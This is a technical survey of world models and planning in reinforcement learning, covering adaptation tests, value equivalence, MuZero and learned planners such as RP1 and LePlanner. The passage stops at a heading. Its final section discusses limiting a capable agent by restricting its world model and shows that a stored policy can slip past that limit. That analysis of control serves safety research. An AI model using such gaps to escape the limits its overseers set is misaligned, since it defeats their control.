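*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a chess model with 4 billion parameters whose training is the closest parallel to AlphaZero's loop. QUEEN connects a Leela network to a general language model. In each round of training, it proposes promising moves and writes an analysis of the position after each. It then combines these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, which becomes its next training example. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds. Two far larger general-purpose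 models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 2071 and 2201 in the same evaluation. QUEEN had a considerable head start, because its Leela network plays at a near-superhuman level without search. The finished model still writes an explanation with its move, but it no longer needs a separate analysis of each later position.

### Deciding when to consult a separate world model

The models discussed so far predict the consequences of actions themselves. A language model can also call a separate world model when it lacks information. *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about photographs, such as what a person would see after turning left. Its system, AVIC, first uses a vision-language model to judge whether the photograph is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the model proposes short sequences of turns and steps, and a separate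 image generator renders the views along the way. The model then picks the most useful sequence and uses the views from it to answer.

These are the results on the SAT-Real benchmark, where the always-on method consults the world model for every question:

| Model that answers | No world model | Always on (12.34 calls per question) | AVIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | 77.3% | 79.3% (0.73 calls) |
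| o1 | 74.6% | 77.3% | 85.3% (1.28 calls) |

OpenAI's o1 reasons at length before it answers, but without a world model it did no better than GPT-4.1, which does not reason this way. More reasoning can't always make up for a view missing from the photograph. With GPT-4.1, AVIC beat the always-on method by only three of the benchmark's 150 questions, but it needed about one seventeenth as many calls.

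Imagined views can also mislead, as in one case where the generator left out a table that the question depended on. In a separate analysis of the always-on method, Yu and colleagues found that 54% of questions needed no imagined view and that imagination helped with only 14%.

Imagining views is decision-time planning, while the choice of when to request them can be a stored policy. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to make that choice, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.1 for each imagined movement and minus 0.5 for a wrong answer given without consulting the world model. With GPT-4o answering the questions, the system scored 77.3%. When wrong answers given without the world model were no longer penalized, the small model skipped the world model too often, and the score fell to 62.7%.

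## What happens when the goal or the environment changes after training?

Suppose the exit from room C, at the end of the right-hand route, now earns 3 instead of 10. Going right is now worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, while going left is still worth 3.6. A planner that simulates both routes with a corrected reward model goes left the next time it reaches the fork. An agent that follows a stored policy keeps going right until someone retrains it, because the entry "right" doesn't include the reward it was based on.

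A planner can make the same mistake if its search ends on an old value estimate. If it looks only two steps ahead, it stops at room C and never simulates the exit. Using C's old stored value of 10, it computes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the right-hand route and goes right, although its reward model is correct. It needs either a third step of search or a new value for C.

Other changes don't affect the rewards. The dynamics change if the same action has a different effect, for example when the door between B and C jams and takes ten steps to get through instead of one. The layout changes if the agent has to find its way through another building. Formally, a new layout also changes the transition function. The agent usually can't see in advance that a door will jam, but it can often see the walls of a new building, so a network trained on many buildings may handle a new one without further learning.

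### A test of local change

Neuroscientists test whether an animal plans with an internal model by changing one part of its environment and watching how widely its behaviour adjusts. With this in mind, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test for artificial agents called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides:

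1. The agent trains everywhere. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so it learns to head for T1 from most places.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now starts every episode near T1, behind a one-way passage, and experiences only that small area.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, and the researchers measure how soon it heads for T2 instead.

An agent that plans well with an accurate model should head for T2 as soon as the third phase begins. It has already experienced the lower reward, and its model still contains the way to T2. The score counts how much training the agent needs before it does so:

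regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of episodes in the i-th evaluation in which the agent reaches T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that always fails for 2,000 steps and always succeeds afterwards has a regret of 2,000. In a small grid world, the results were:

| Agent | Regret after the local change |
|---|---|
| Learned model, full planning at every step | 0 |
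| Learned model, one value update per step | 1,720 |
| Sarsa (no model) | 14,920 |
| Q-learning (no model) | 39,520 |

The first agent still had no regret when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth or added irrelevant information that made the state space five times as large. An agent whose model predicted the state five steps ahead did badly, with a regret of 34,770. Its model's predictions still reflected the old policy, because the state five steps ahead depends on the policy the agent follows in between.

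The researchers tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was coming almost to rest at the bottom. MuZero's regret was 2,240 in the best of six reported settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. It reused much of what it had learned, but an ideal planner would have had no regret. Increasing its search from 50 to 100 simulations made no substantial difference. PlaNet received no score because it couldn't solve the original task. It probably failed because reaching an end point took 80 to 120 steps. The study did not test Dreamer.

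### Why MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer adapted poorly

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) made the test pass-or-fail. An agent passes if it reaches near-optimal performance everywhere while it is still training only near T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated robot arm with two targets. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted to the change.

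MuZero's difficulty resembles that of the two-step search at the fork. It trains its value function partly on stored values from earlier searches. After the change, the agent doesn't revisit situations far from T1, so the training targets for those situations still reflect the reward of 4. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains MuZero's poor result.

PlaNet has no value function that could go out of date. Even with a very large search of 4,000 candidates, 25 rounds and a horizon of 50, or 5 million model steps per decision, it failed because its model predicted the wrong rewards. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both train their models on stored experience, and after the change most of that experience shows the old reward at T1. When the researchers deleted this stored experience at the moment of the change, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks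 often lose what they have learned about situations that no longer appear in their training data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Even with an accurate model, an agent has to plan for the right states. The researchers compared simple agents that kept their models in tables and learned the original task about equally well. One updated the values of randomly chosen states and adapted to the new reward. Another updated only the value of the state it was in, so the new reward never affected values outside the area around T1. This agent ended up moving back and forth and earned less than Sarsa, which still went to T1 and collected its reward of 1.

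Wan and colleagues used these findings to repair a version of Dyna with a linear model, in which learning about one state affects few others. The original version planned from states that could never occur. When they made it plan from states the agent had visited, it came close to optimal performance after the change, even when half of the car's actions were random. The same method with neural networks failed because its model either kept predicting the old reward or lost what it had learned about other areas.

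Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved this problem by changing which memories the agent deletes. An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest entries when it is full. Theirs deletes the oldest entry near the new one, once that neighbourhood holds enough entries. New experience at T1 therefore replaces old experience at T1, while memories of T2 remain. A separate network determines which states are near each other. At the start of training, it learns from random movements which states are one action apart.

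With this memory, neural Dyna-Q, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all came close to optimal performance after the change. On the robot arm, DreamerV2's model correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary memory, it predicted about 2.5. With a small ordinary memory, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but no longer predicted the one at T2 correctly. The Dyna-Q agent also needed to store only about 30,000 transitions in Mountain Car, instead of 4.5 million.

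The same repair worked for PlaNet, which searches before each action, and DreamerV2, which stores a policy. So an agent can adapt its stored policy to a new reward throughout the environment without revisiting most of it, as long as it keeps training the policy in a model that is still accurate. These experiments changed only rewards, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. If the dynamics also changed, the network that estimates which states are near each other would have to keep learning too.

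### Storing answers for many goals

An agent can prepare for some changes by storing more than one answer. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal g as an extra input:

π(a | s, g)

At the fork, the policy can store "left" for the exit from A and "right" for the exit from C, and a user can switch between them without retraining. It can learn from recordings that don't include rewards. If a recorded run went from the fork through B to C, training can treat either B or C as the goal and the recorded actions as a way to get there. The policy contains a route to each exit but no information about the rewards at the exits, so after the reward is cut from 10 to 3, something else has to choose the goal.

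Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared four goal-conditioned methods with two others that learn from the same recordings. HILP learns internal states whose distances match the number of steps between them, along with a policy for moving in any given direction among those states. PLDM learns a world model and searches with MPPI, scoring each plan by how close its predicted states are to the goal. The agent had to reach a random point in a neighbouring room:

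| Method | Success with good recordings | Success if no recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Four goal-conditioned policies | 86–96% | 8–26% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM (planning) | 80% | 34% |

With plenty of good data, the stored policies did better than the planner. When no recordings passed through the door, the goal-conditioned policies had never trained on a goal in the other room, and most of their attempts failed. HILP could learn its directions within each room, so they still worked. The goal-conditioned policies also did badly when the recordings were short or consisted of random movements, because their training then lacked distant goals.

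Even with good data, a network that outputs the next action may fail to reach a distant goal. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) describes an early attempt to replace search on a frozen world model with a controller. The network could identify the action between two neighbouring internal states almost perfectly, but following a straight line of internal states from start to goal worked poorly because the line was not a valid route between distant states. The final version takes the goal as an input and only has to choose the next action towards it.

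Successor features store what follows from each action, separately from what those results are worth. They describe each event by a list of features φ and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

ψ(s, a) = expected φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

One feature marks the exit from A and another marks the exit from C. At the fork, going left has ψ = (0.9, 0) and going right has ψ = (0, 0.81). With the old weights w = (4, 10), going left is worth 3.6 and going right is worth 8.1. With the new weights (4, 3), going left is still worth 3.6 but going right is worth only 2.43, so the agent immediately goes left without searching or retraining. In *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, a later version of their 2022 paper, Alver and Precup note that methods of this kind can count as decision-time planning with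 models learned in advance.

The new reward has to be a weighted sum of the stored features. If treasure appears in room B, these two features can't represent it. The stored sums also depend on the policy the agent follows after its first action. Suppose room A had a north and a south exit, and the old policy always took the north one. The stored result of going left would never include the south exit, however large its new reward. An agent can store successor features for several policies and choose the best action among them, but the best route for a new reward may not belong to any of those policies.

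A world model with a structured state has a similar limit. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) points out that the internal states of most neural world models are tied to the task they were trained for. The paper's model predicts rewards only from a set of symbols within its state, so it can adapt to a new reward without further interaction, as long as that reward depends on those symbols.

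### Giving a planner a new goal

Sobal and colleagues also tested the goal of staying away from something, which no goal-conditioned policy can express. Another agent chased the learner by the shortest path. For PLDM, they reversed the sign of the planning objective, so the planner searched for states far from the pursuer. For HILP, they reversed the direction of movement. Neither PLDM nor HILP had any further training, and PLDM escaped more often and kept a greater distance than HILP.

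In robotics, the user often specifies the goal with a picture. The encoder turns it into an internal state z_g, and the planner looks for the actions that end closest to it:

a* = argmin ‖ẑ_end − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_end is the predicted state at the end of the plan. A new goal requires only a new picture. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) warns that repeated planning of this kind makes progress only if a smaller distance means the agent is closer to success. The earlier example of an agent on the wrong side of a wall shows how this condition can fail.

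Success rates for new goals can also be misleading. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested this type of planner on 90 object-handling tasks. Standing still solved 69 of them, because many tasks began close enough to the goal to count as successes, so 69 is the useful baseline. The cross-entropy method solved 75 with one pretrained world model and 80 with another. After the researchers adapted the models using demonstrations of other tasks, it solved 82 and 84. Adaptation therefore more than doubled the first model's gain over standing still, from 6 tasks to 13.

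When the goal is given as a description, the planner needs a reward model that can recognize when the agent has reached it. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reports that the error of reward models trained on labelled examples rose by 138% in new domains. The paper's method, StateFactory, breaks a text description of the scene into a structured hierarchy and computes rewards by comparing that hierarchy with the goal. Planning with these rewards raised success rates by about 22% over a purely reactive policy on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

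### When actions have new effects

Suppose the rewards are 4 and 10 again, but the door between B and C jams. If getting through takes two steps instead of one, going right is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A planner with the old model overestimates this as 8.1 but still chooses the better exit. If getting through takes ten steps, going right is worth only 0.9¹¹ × 10 ≈ 3.14, and the planner chooses the worse exit. Successor features go wrong in the same way, because the stored 0.81 should now be 0.31, and new reward weights can't correct this.

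A planner can correct its model while it acts. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) added this to model-predictive control. After executing the start of a plan, the agent compares the predicted next state with the observed one, adjusts the model to reduce the difference, and plans again. A single update before each replanning was enough to improve success substantially on a range of goal-reaching tasks. According to *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), AdaJEPA trains on a limited number of recent transitions and returns to the original model after each task. The reset keeps a temporary disturbance from permanently damaging the model, but the agent must relearn a lasting change in every task.

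*JEPA-TTT* (2026) separates knowledge of the dynamics from knowledge of the task. It freezes the reward model and the encoder before deployment and updates only the part that predicts the effects of actions. In the paper's examples of changed environments, the agent ranked the worse of two plans higher without this update and ranked them correctly with it. The planner and its objective stayed the same. This works only if the frozen encoder still represents the changed situation well, since the agent cannot update it.

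### Unseen layouts

Alver and Precup compared the two styles of planning with the rest of the agent held fixed. Their theory concerns models that are good enough for planning, meaning that any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. If both planners have such a model and finish planning, they reach equally good policies. The same holds after a change of task, once both models have become good enough again. These results follow almost directly from the definition, and they don't cover how long either planner needs. In a small grid world, simple versions of the planners that used tables instead of neural networks performed equally well both before and after the researchers moved the goal.

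The result changed when the agents used neural networks. On four small navigation tasks, the decision-time agent did as well as the background agent or better. The decision-time agent used its model only to search and trained its value function on real experience. The background agent, a neural version of Dyna-Q, also trained its value function on simulated experience, including some from early in training, when the model was still poor.

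The researchers then trained both agents on grids with random patterns of deadly lava and tested them on rotated versions with different amounts of lava. The decision-time agent did significantly better on all the new grids. It could search for a route there, while the background agent had only its stored values. The decision-time agent also adapted better when both agents could train on the new grids. However, the background agent had already done worse on the original grids, so bad simulated data probably explains part of the gap. A background agent that uses less simulated data early on might close some of that gap.

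Sobal and colleagues found a clearer difference in mazes. They trained each method on random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts and tested it on new ones. Every method solved at least 97% of trials when trained and tested on a single maze. PLDM did best on the new mazes and could solve them after training on only five layouts. The stored policies, including HILP's, did worse the more a new maze differed from the training mazes.

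Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman agents had gained little from searching in new mazes, but their search relied on a value function learned in the old ones, which PLDM doesn't use. PLDM's maze model also represents the layout as a grid and applies the same learned rules of movement everywhere, which may account for part of its success. In the two-room task, planning took 13.4 seconds for a 200-step episode, about 100 times as long as the 0.12 seconds needed with a stored policy. All of these mazes were small and had no random events.

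Other learned parts of a planner have to generalize too. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) trained a new measure of distance to the goal in a room with one wall and one doorway, then moved the wall and the doorway. In all 16 combinations of new layout and goal, the new measure ranked positions by their true walking distance more accurately than the original. The test covered only the measure, without a planner. Zhao identifies a different risk: most planners that generate their own intermediate targets pursue targets that are impossible to reach. Training a separate network to reject such targets improved several kinds of planning agents.

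Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, offer a theoretical reason why planning can transfer better than imitation. The observation that going right leads to room B is useful for every task in the building. An expert's decision to go right is useful only for the task the expert was doing. Suppose there are C tasks with the same dynamics, S states and H steps per episode, and the agent trains on K episodes in total. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the shortfall from the best possible return is

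planner, on every task: at most about 1/√K

imitator, on average in the worst case: at least about min(H, H·S·C / K)

The number of tasks appears only in the imitator's formula. The planner has an advantage only when there is a way to judge success on each new task and there are roughly H⁴·S·A/ε tasks or more, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε the acceptable shortfall. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 40 million tasks. The theorem therefore can't explain by itself why a planner would outperform an imitator in an experiment with a few dozen tasks.

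Zhang and colleagues built a robot system that uses a vision-language model to judge success. The model proposes a movement, a world model generates a video of the likely result, and the vision-language model checks the video and corrects the movement before the robot carries it out. The system did better than leading imitation-trained policies on new layouts and on long tasks made up of familiar parts. When the researchers moved an object, the imitation policies tended to reach for where it had been during training.

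## Can a planner be detached from one world model and attached to another?

Moving a planner to a new world model can mean two things. Developers commonly run the same search program on many models and train whatever else it needs for each one. Much more rarely, a developer connects a finished planner, including everything it has learned, to a new model and gets good decisions immediately. A general planner with a replaceable model requires this second kind of transfer.

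Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that any planning algorithm for Markov decision processes could run on MuZero's learned model, because the model supplies states and rewards. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, the program still ran, but its scores fell sharply.

### A search program needs a way to score plans

The cross-entropy method (CEM) has no learned parts and only needs a score for each action sequence, so it should be the easiest planner to move between world models. PlaNet's model provides that score by predicting rewards, and Hafner and colleagues could replace the model with the real simulator without changing the planner. Many recent world models learn from recordings without rewards, so their planners usually score a plan by how close its predicted final state is to the model's encoding of a goal image, or they use a learned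 critic.

In the two-room test by Sommer and Schilling, the critic helped CEM reach distant goals on LeWorldModel but not on PLDM. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must move into a given pose, the critic lowered CEM's success rate from 98.7% to 88.0% on LeWorldModel and from 96.7% to 75.3% on PLDM. A developer who connects CEM to a new model therefore has to find out which score works with that model.

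Training can make the distances between a model's internal states more useful for planning. Li and colleagues trained their normalizing-flow model with an added inverse-dynamics objective, which requires a network to infer the agent's action from two successive internal states. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, CEM succeeded 86% of the time with this objective and 34% without it, in one training run each. The model's encoder is invertible, so both versions kept all the information in the image, but they arranged it differently, and CEM worked well only with the arrangement learned under the added objective.

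Even perfect predictions don't guarantee a good choice. In a robot task, Li and colleagues had their model choose among 50 candidate action sequences in each of 50 scenes, and its choice succeeded 46% of the time. When they replaced the predicted end states with the ones the simulator produced, success rose only to 54%. A robot can complete the task partway through a sequence and then end up in a position that looks unlike the goal picture, so a sequence that works gets a poor distance score.

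### Equally accurate models can rank goals in opposite orders

Sommer and Schilling proved that accuracy alone can't fix this problem. Take a model that predicts every internal state exactly, and stretch its coordinates with an invertible matrix A. The new encoder and the new prediction function are

E′(s) = A · E(s)

h′(z, a) = A · h(A⁻¹z, a)

The new function undoes the stretch, makes the old prediction, and stretches the result. Its predictions are exactly as accurate as before, but the distances have changed.

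Suppose the agent's state is at (0, 0), one goal is at (3, 0) and another is at (0, 4). The first goal is closer, at a distance of 3 rather than 4. If A doubles the first coordinate, the first goal moves to (6, 0) and the second becomes closer. By the theorem, such a pair of models exists whenever the state and the two goals do not all lie on one line, and the ratio of the distances can be arbitrarily large. The same arithmetic applies to a planner that compares two plans for one goal. If the goal is at (0, 0) and the plans end at (3, 0) and (0, 4), doubling the first coordinate reverses which plan the planner prefers.

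The theorem shows that a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that distance is a good score, though it doesn't show that distance is always a bad one. A usable score therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a critic or an extra training objective. Irreversible actions are another difficulty, because the distance between two internal states is the same in both directions. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved back out.

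### Value equivalence

MuZero's designers built its model specifically for its planner, training all the networks together on the rewards, values and policies that the search uses. Schrittwieser and colleagues call it "potentially problematic" to learn a representation, learn a model and plan in three separate stages. An agent built that way can't adjust its representation or model to improve planning, and small modelling errors may then grow during a search.

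Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a precise form. A planner uses a model to compute Bellman updates. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

T_π v(s) = average of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

where π chooses the action and the model supplies r and s′. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same update for every π in Π and every v in V. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't distinguish the two models.

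The corridor shows how wrong such a model can be. Going right at the fork really leads to room B, which is worth 9, so the update gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Suppose a model predicts instead that going right leads to room C (worth 10) five times in six and to room A (worth 4) one time in six. Its update is

0.9 × (5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 4) = 8.1

The model predicts the right value even though it is wrong about the building. Suppose the exit from C earns 4.4 instead of 10, and the developer corrects the reward. Going right is really worth 0.81 × 4.4 ≈ 3.56, slightly less than the 3.6 for going left. The model gives 0.9 × (5/6 × 4.4 + 1/6 × 4) = 3.90 for going right, so the planner goes right when it should go left, because the model was equivalent to the real corridor only for the old values.

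Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions to the two sets can only rule out models, never admit new ones. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. They also put a limit on how much freedom is left. If the rewards are known, and the sets contain m sufficiently different policies and k independent functions, the dimension of the space of equivalent transition models is at most

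|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k)

for |S| states and |A| actions. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free transition probabilities. Four policies and five functions leave at most 10 × (40 − 20) = 200 dimensions, and four policies and ten functions leave none.

This freedom helps a model with few parameters because it doesn't have to represent details the planner never uses. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state. In two small games, planning with the value-equivalent models gave better policies at every model size they report, and the advantage was largest for the smallest models.

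The drawback is that the model suits a particular set of policies and values. *What model does MuZero learn?* explains that a later version of the theory, in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), guarantees optimal planning if the model gives the right values for every deterministic policy. MuZero learns from the action sequences in its own games, which cover far fewer policies.

### What MuZero's model gets right

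*What model does MuZero learn?* measured how far MuZero's model falls short of value equivalence. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For sequences of actions, they compared the total reward each model predicted with the total reward in the real environment. When the actions followed the agent's own behaviour, predictions one or two steps ahead were almost perfect. Errors grew with each further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training had covered, so MuZero's model isn't strictly value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

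Next, the researchers examined every possible sequence of 8 actions in the pole task and every sequence of 4 in the other tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents learned later. In the pole and landing tasks, the early models were badly wrong about those policies. A more thorough planner attached to such a model would be unlikely to find the better policy, because the model doesn't predict that it is better.

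To test the model without MuZero's other networks, the researchers replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model and gave every action the same prior. Search on the learned model then worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. The planner did much better when the researchers restored the policy prior, partly because the prior keeps the search near familiar actions. In the pole task, the model's prediction errors were smaller on the sequences explored with the prior than on those explored without it. MuZero's model therefore depends on MuZero's policy, and a developer who moved only the model to another planner would lose the policy's protection against the model's errors.

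In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder that turns the model's internal states back into boards and screens. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, the decoded boards stayed accurate for several moves ahead but were blurry after 20. In the Atari games, the decoded screens contained more mistakes the further ahead the model predicted, especially in small moving objects. The ball in Breakout was missing even from the decoded current screen. The decoder worked less well on positions from early in training, which the finished agent no longer reached. These models probably contain more visual detail than an ordinary MuZero's, because the researchers trained them partly to reconstruct the observations.

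MuZero plays well with such a model partly because tree search averages many values. In Go, the model overestimated some imagined positions and underestimated others, so the average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single distant estimate. Averaging has limits when errors accumulate. With thousands of simulations per move, the agents kept improving in Go and Gomoku but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. A planner that picks the single highest estimate, as the breadth-first one did, doesn't benefit from averaging.

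Guei and colleagues also found that some imagined moves break the rules, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and that the boards decoded after these moves were blurry. MuZero's policy gives such moves little probability, but another planner would need its own list of legal moves to avoid them.

### RP1: a learned planner for a frozen model

Instead of training the model to suit the planner, a developer can keep the model fixed and train the planner to suit it. Sommer and Schilling's RP1 starts with a plan of zeros for the next 25 actions, in five blocks of five, and improves it eight times. Each time, it runs the plan through the world model, and the critic estimates the number of steps v that would remain at the end. The program also computes the gradient g, which describes how v would change with a small change to each action. A small network f then revises the plan:

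plan ← plan + f(plan, v, g)

RP1's network can learn when to use the gradient g and when to ignore it, whereas gradient descent would always move against g. During training, the program calculates through the frozen world model how each revision affects the final v, and adjusts f to lower that final v. RP1 uses 9 rollouts per decision, one for the first plan and one for each revision, while CEM uses 9,000.

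The table compares RP1's success rate with the best result among five other planners, including CEM with either score. Two of the five are partly learned.

| Task | LeWorldModel: best rival | LeWorldModel: RP1 | PLDM: best rival | PLDM: RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Two rooms, 100 steps | 92.7% | 99.3% | 53.3% | 94.0% |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | 80.3% | 95.3% | 80.0% | 87.3% |
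| Moving a cube, 25 steps | 80.0% | 92.7% | 75.3% | 85.3% |
| Moving a cube, 100 steps | 77.7% | 85.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |

RP1 matches or beats the other methods in every test except the two-room task with nearby goals on PLDM, where two of them score slightly higher. The cube scores overstate the methods' skill, because a robot that does nothing succeeds 56.0% of the time at 25 steps and 45.3% at 100. RP1's saving in time is smaller than its saving in rollouts, because a graphics processor can run many of CEM's rollouts at once. On the cube task, RP1 was 13 times as fast as CEM for one robot and 67 times as fast for 50 robots sharing a processor.

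RP1's design and settings can be reused with a new world model, but Sommer and Schilling train new weights for every world model and every goal distance. The network receives only the plan, a number v and a gradient g, not the internal state or the goal. Any differentiable model with a critic can supply these inputs, but the scale and structure of v and g change with the model's internal states, which is why the weights are retrained. Sommer and Schilling don't report how well an RP1 trained on one model performs on another.

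Moving the planner also takes some access to the environment. Training uses only recordings, but the researchers chose among 36 combinations of saved critics and planners by testing them in the simulator, a step CEM doesn't need. With six training runs, this testing took 43,200 episodes for each combination of task, goal distance and world model.

The learned planner can also come to rely on its model's mistakes. On the cube task, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper after a missed grasp, and RP1 produced plans that relied on this. Sommer and Schilling collected RP1's real attempts, trained the world model further on them, and then retrained RP1. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0%, and the same procedure with PLDM raised it from 85.3% to 93.3%. CEM could have used the corrected model immediately, without the retraining that RP1 received.

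### LePlanner: refining a plan in four passes

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) also trained a planner for a frozen LeWorldModel. The planner proposes five blocks of actions, runs them through the model, and revises the whole plan three times. It uses 20 predicted transitions per decision, from four rollouts of five blocks each. CEM, with 300 candidates and 30 rounds, uses 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000. RP1 uses 45 but also computes gradients while planning, which LePlanner does only in training.

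LePlanner has no critic and scores a plan by d, the squared distance between a predicted internal state and the goal's. At first, the researchers trained it to minimize d at the end of the plan. The resulting planner succeeded in 88% of Push-T trials when it executed all five blocks before replanning, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block, even though replanning more often should help. Each new plan again set the time for reaching the goal five blocks ahead, so the planner kept approaching the goal but delaying its arrival.

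The new objective uses q, the number of blocks that the recorded agent took to reach the goal:

loss = d_q + 0.5 × (average of d after block q)

Two plans for reaching a goal one block away can end equally close to it even if one arrives later. The slower plan's distances from the goal after each block are 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023 and 0.014. The faster plan arrives after one block and stays, with distances of 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015 and 0.014. The old objective scores both plans 0.014, while the new one scores the slower plan 0.106 and the faster plan 0.022. With the new objective, success when replanning after every block rose from 52% to 94%.

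The paper's abstract reports that LePlanner scored 98% on Push-T, but its results section reports 94%. According to the appendix, the researchers selected the 98% from eleven sets of trials that averaged 94.5%, so 94% is the fairer figure. CEM scored 34% when it replanned after every block and 90% when it executed the whole plan. With 50 trials per test, Bansal and colleagues don't count differences below about eight points as results, so LePlanner roughly equals CEM at its best setting on Push-T. LePlanner's clear advantage is that it was 3 to 49 times as fast as CEM per episode across the four tasks.

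LePlanner takes LeWorldModel's internal states as input, 192 numbers for each image, so its weights depend on how LeWorldModel encodes a scene. Bansal and colleagues trained a separate planner for each task, each with its own version of LeWorldModel. Giving a finished LePlanner more revisions also doesn't improve it much. In a test with an earlier version, predicted outcomes improved up to the fifth revision and then got worse. CEM isn't trained for a set number of rounds, but more search can still exploit the model's errors.

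### From separable to fused

These systems differ in what a developer would have to retrain after replacing the world model with another model of the same environment. The table lists them from most to least separable.

| System | What carries over | What needs new training |
|---|---|---|
| CEM with a model that predicts rewards, as in PlaNet | the complete planner | nothing |
| CEM or MPPI with a goal picture | the search | a critic, if distance is misleading |
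| RP1 | the design and settings | the revision network and the critic |
| LePlanner | the design and most settings | the whole planner |
| TD-MPC2 | the search | the policy and value function, normally with the model |
| MuZero | the search | the policy and value function, normally with the model |
| Dreamer | the training procedure | the actor and critic |
| The Sokoban network | nothing | everything |

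RP1 ranks as more separable than LePlanner because it receives less information specific to one model. Both rank as more separable than MuZero, although their planning rules are learned and MuZero's is a fixed program. They depend on the world model, but it doesn't depend on them, and other planners can use it equally well. MuZero's planner and model depend on each other, because its search relies on the learned policy and its model is accurate mainly for the actions that policy favours.

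TD-MPC2 also trains its model, policy and value function together, but its planner should be slightly easier to detach from its model. Its search depends less on the policy, and its model also learns to predict the next internal state. This comparison is based on the two agents' designs, since no experiment has compared them by exchanging their models.

After training, Dreamer has no planner to move to another world model, and its actor can use only the internal states of the model it trained with. The Sokoban network's planner is the hardest to detach because the same weights predict the effect of a push and plan the route.

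Among systems that need new training, the amount required varies widely. Once the world model had encoded the recordings, training LePlanner took about 89 minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. Replacing MuZero's model would normally mean retraining the entire agent.

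## If planning is built into a policy, does a world model still set its limits?

A developer who can replace a planner's model can also choose what to leave out of it. If the model of the corridor has no entry for a cellar, the planner can't form a plan to go there, however long it searches. This suggests a way to limit a capable agent: give it a general planner and control what its model covers. The argument runs as follows:

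1. A planner can pursue only outcomes that its model represents.
2. The planner is the same in every domain, so it adds no knowledge of its own.
3. The model therefore sets the agent's reach, meaning the range of outcomes it can deliberately bring about.

The argument that a world model sets an agent's limits works fairly well for PlaNet, which has no learned policy or value function. The model sets only an upper limit, since a short horizon or a small search can restrict the agent further. A model that leaves something out can still be useful. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

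Suppose the developer trains a policy with the full model of the corridor and then deletes the model's entry for the exit from room C. A planner now goes left and the stored policy still goes right, as happened when the reward there changed. The stored rule is itself knowledge about this corridor, so the claim that the planner adds no knowledge fails here. The claim about represented outcomes holds only for training, and only if the policy learns entirely from imagined experience, since Q-learning can learn to go right without any model.

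A separate world model therefore doesn't set a stored policy's limits once training ends. The policy might still need the knowledge that such a model contains. If so, the policy would be limited by what it knows about the world, wherever that knowledge is stored.

### What a policy for many goals must contain

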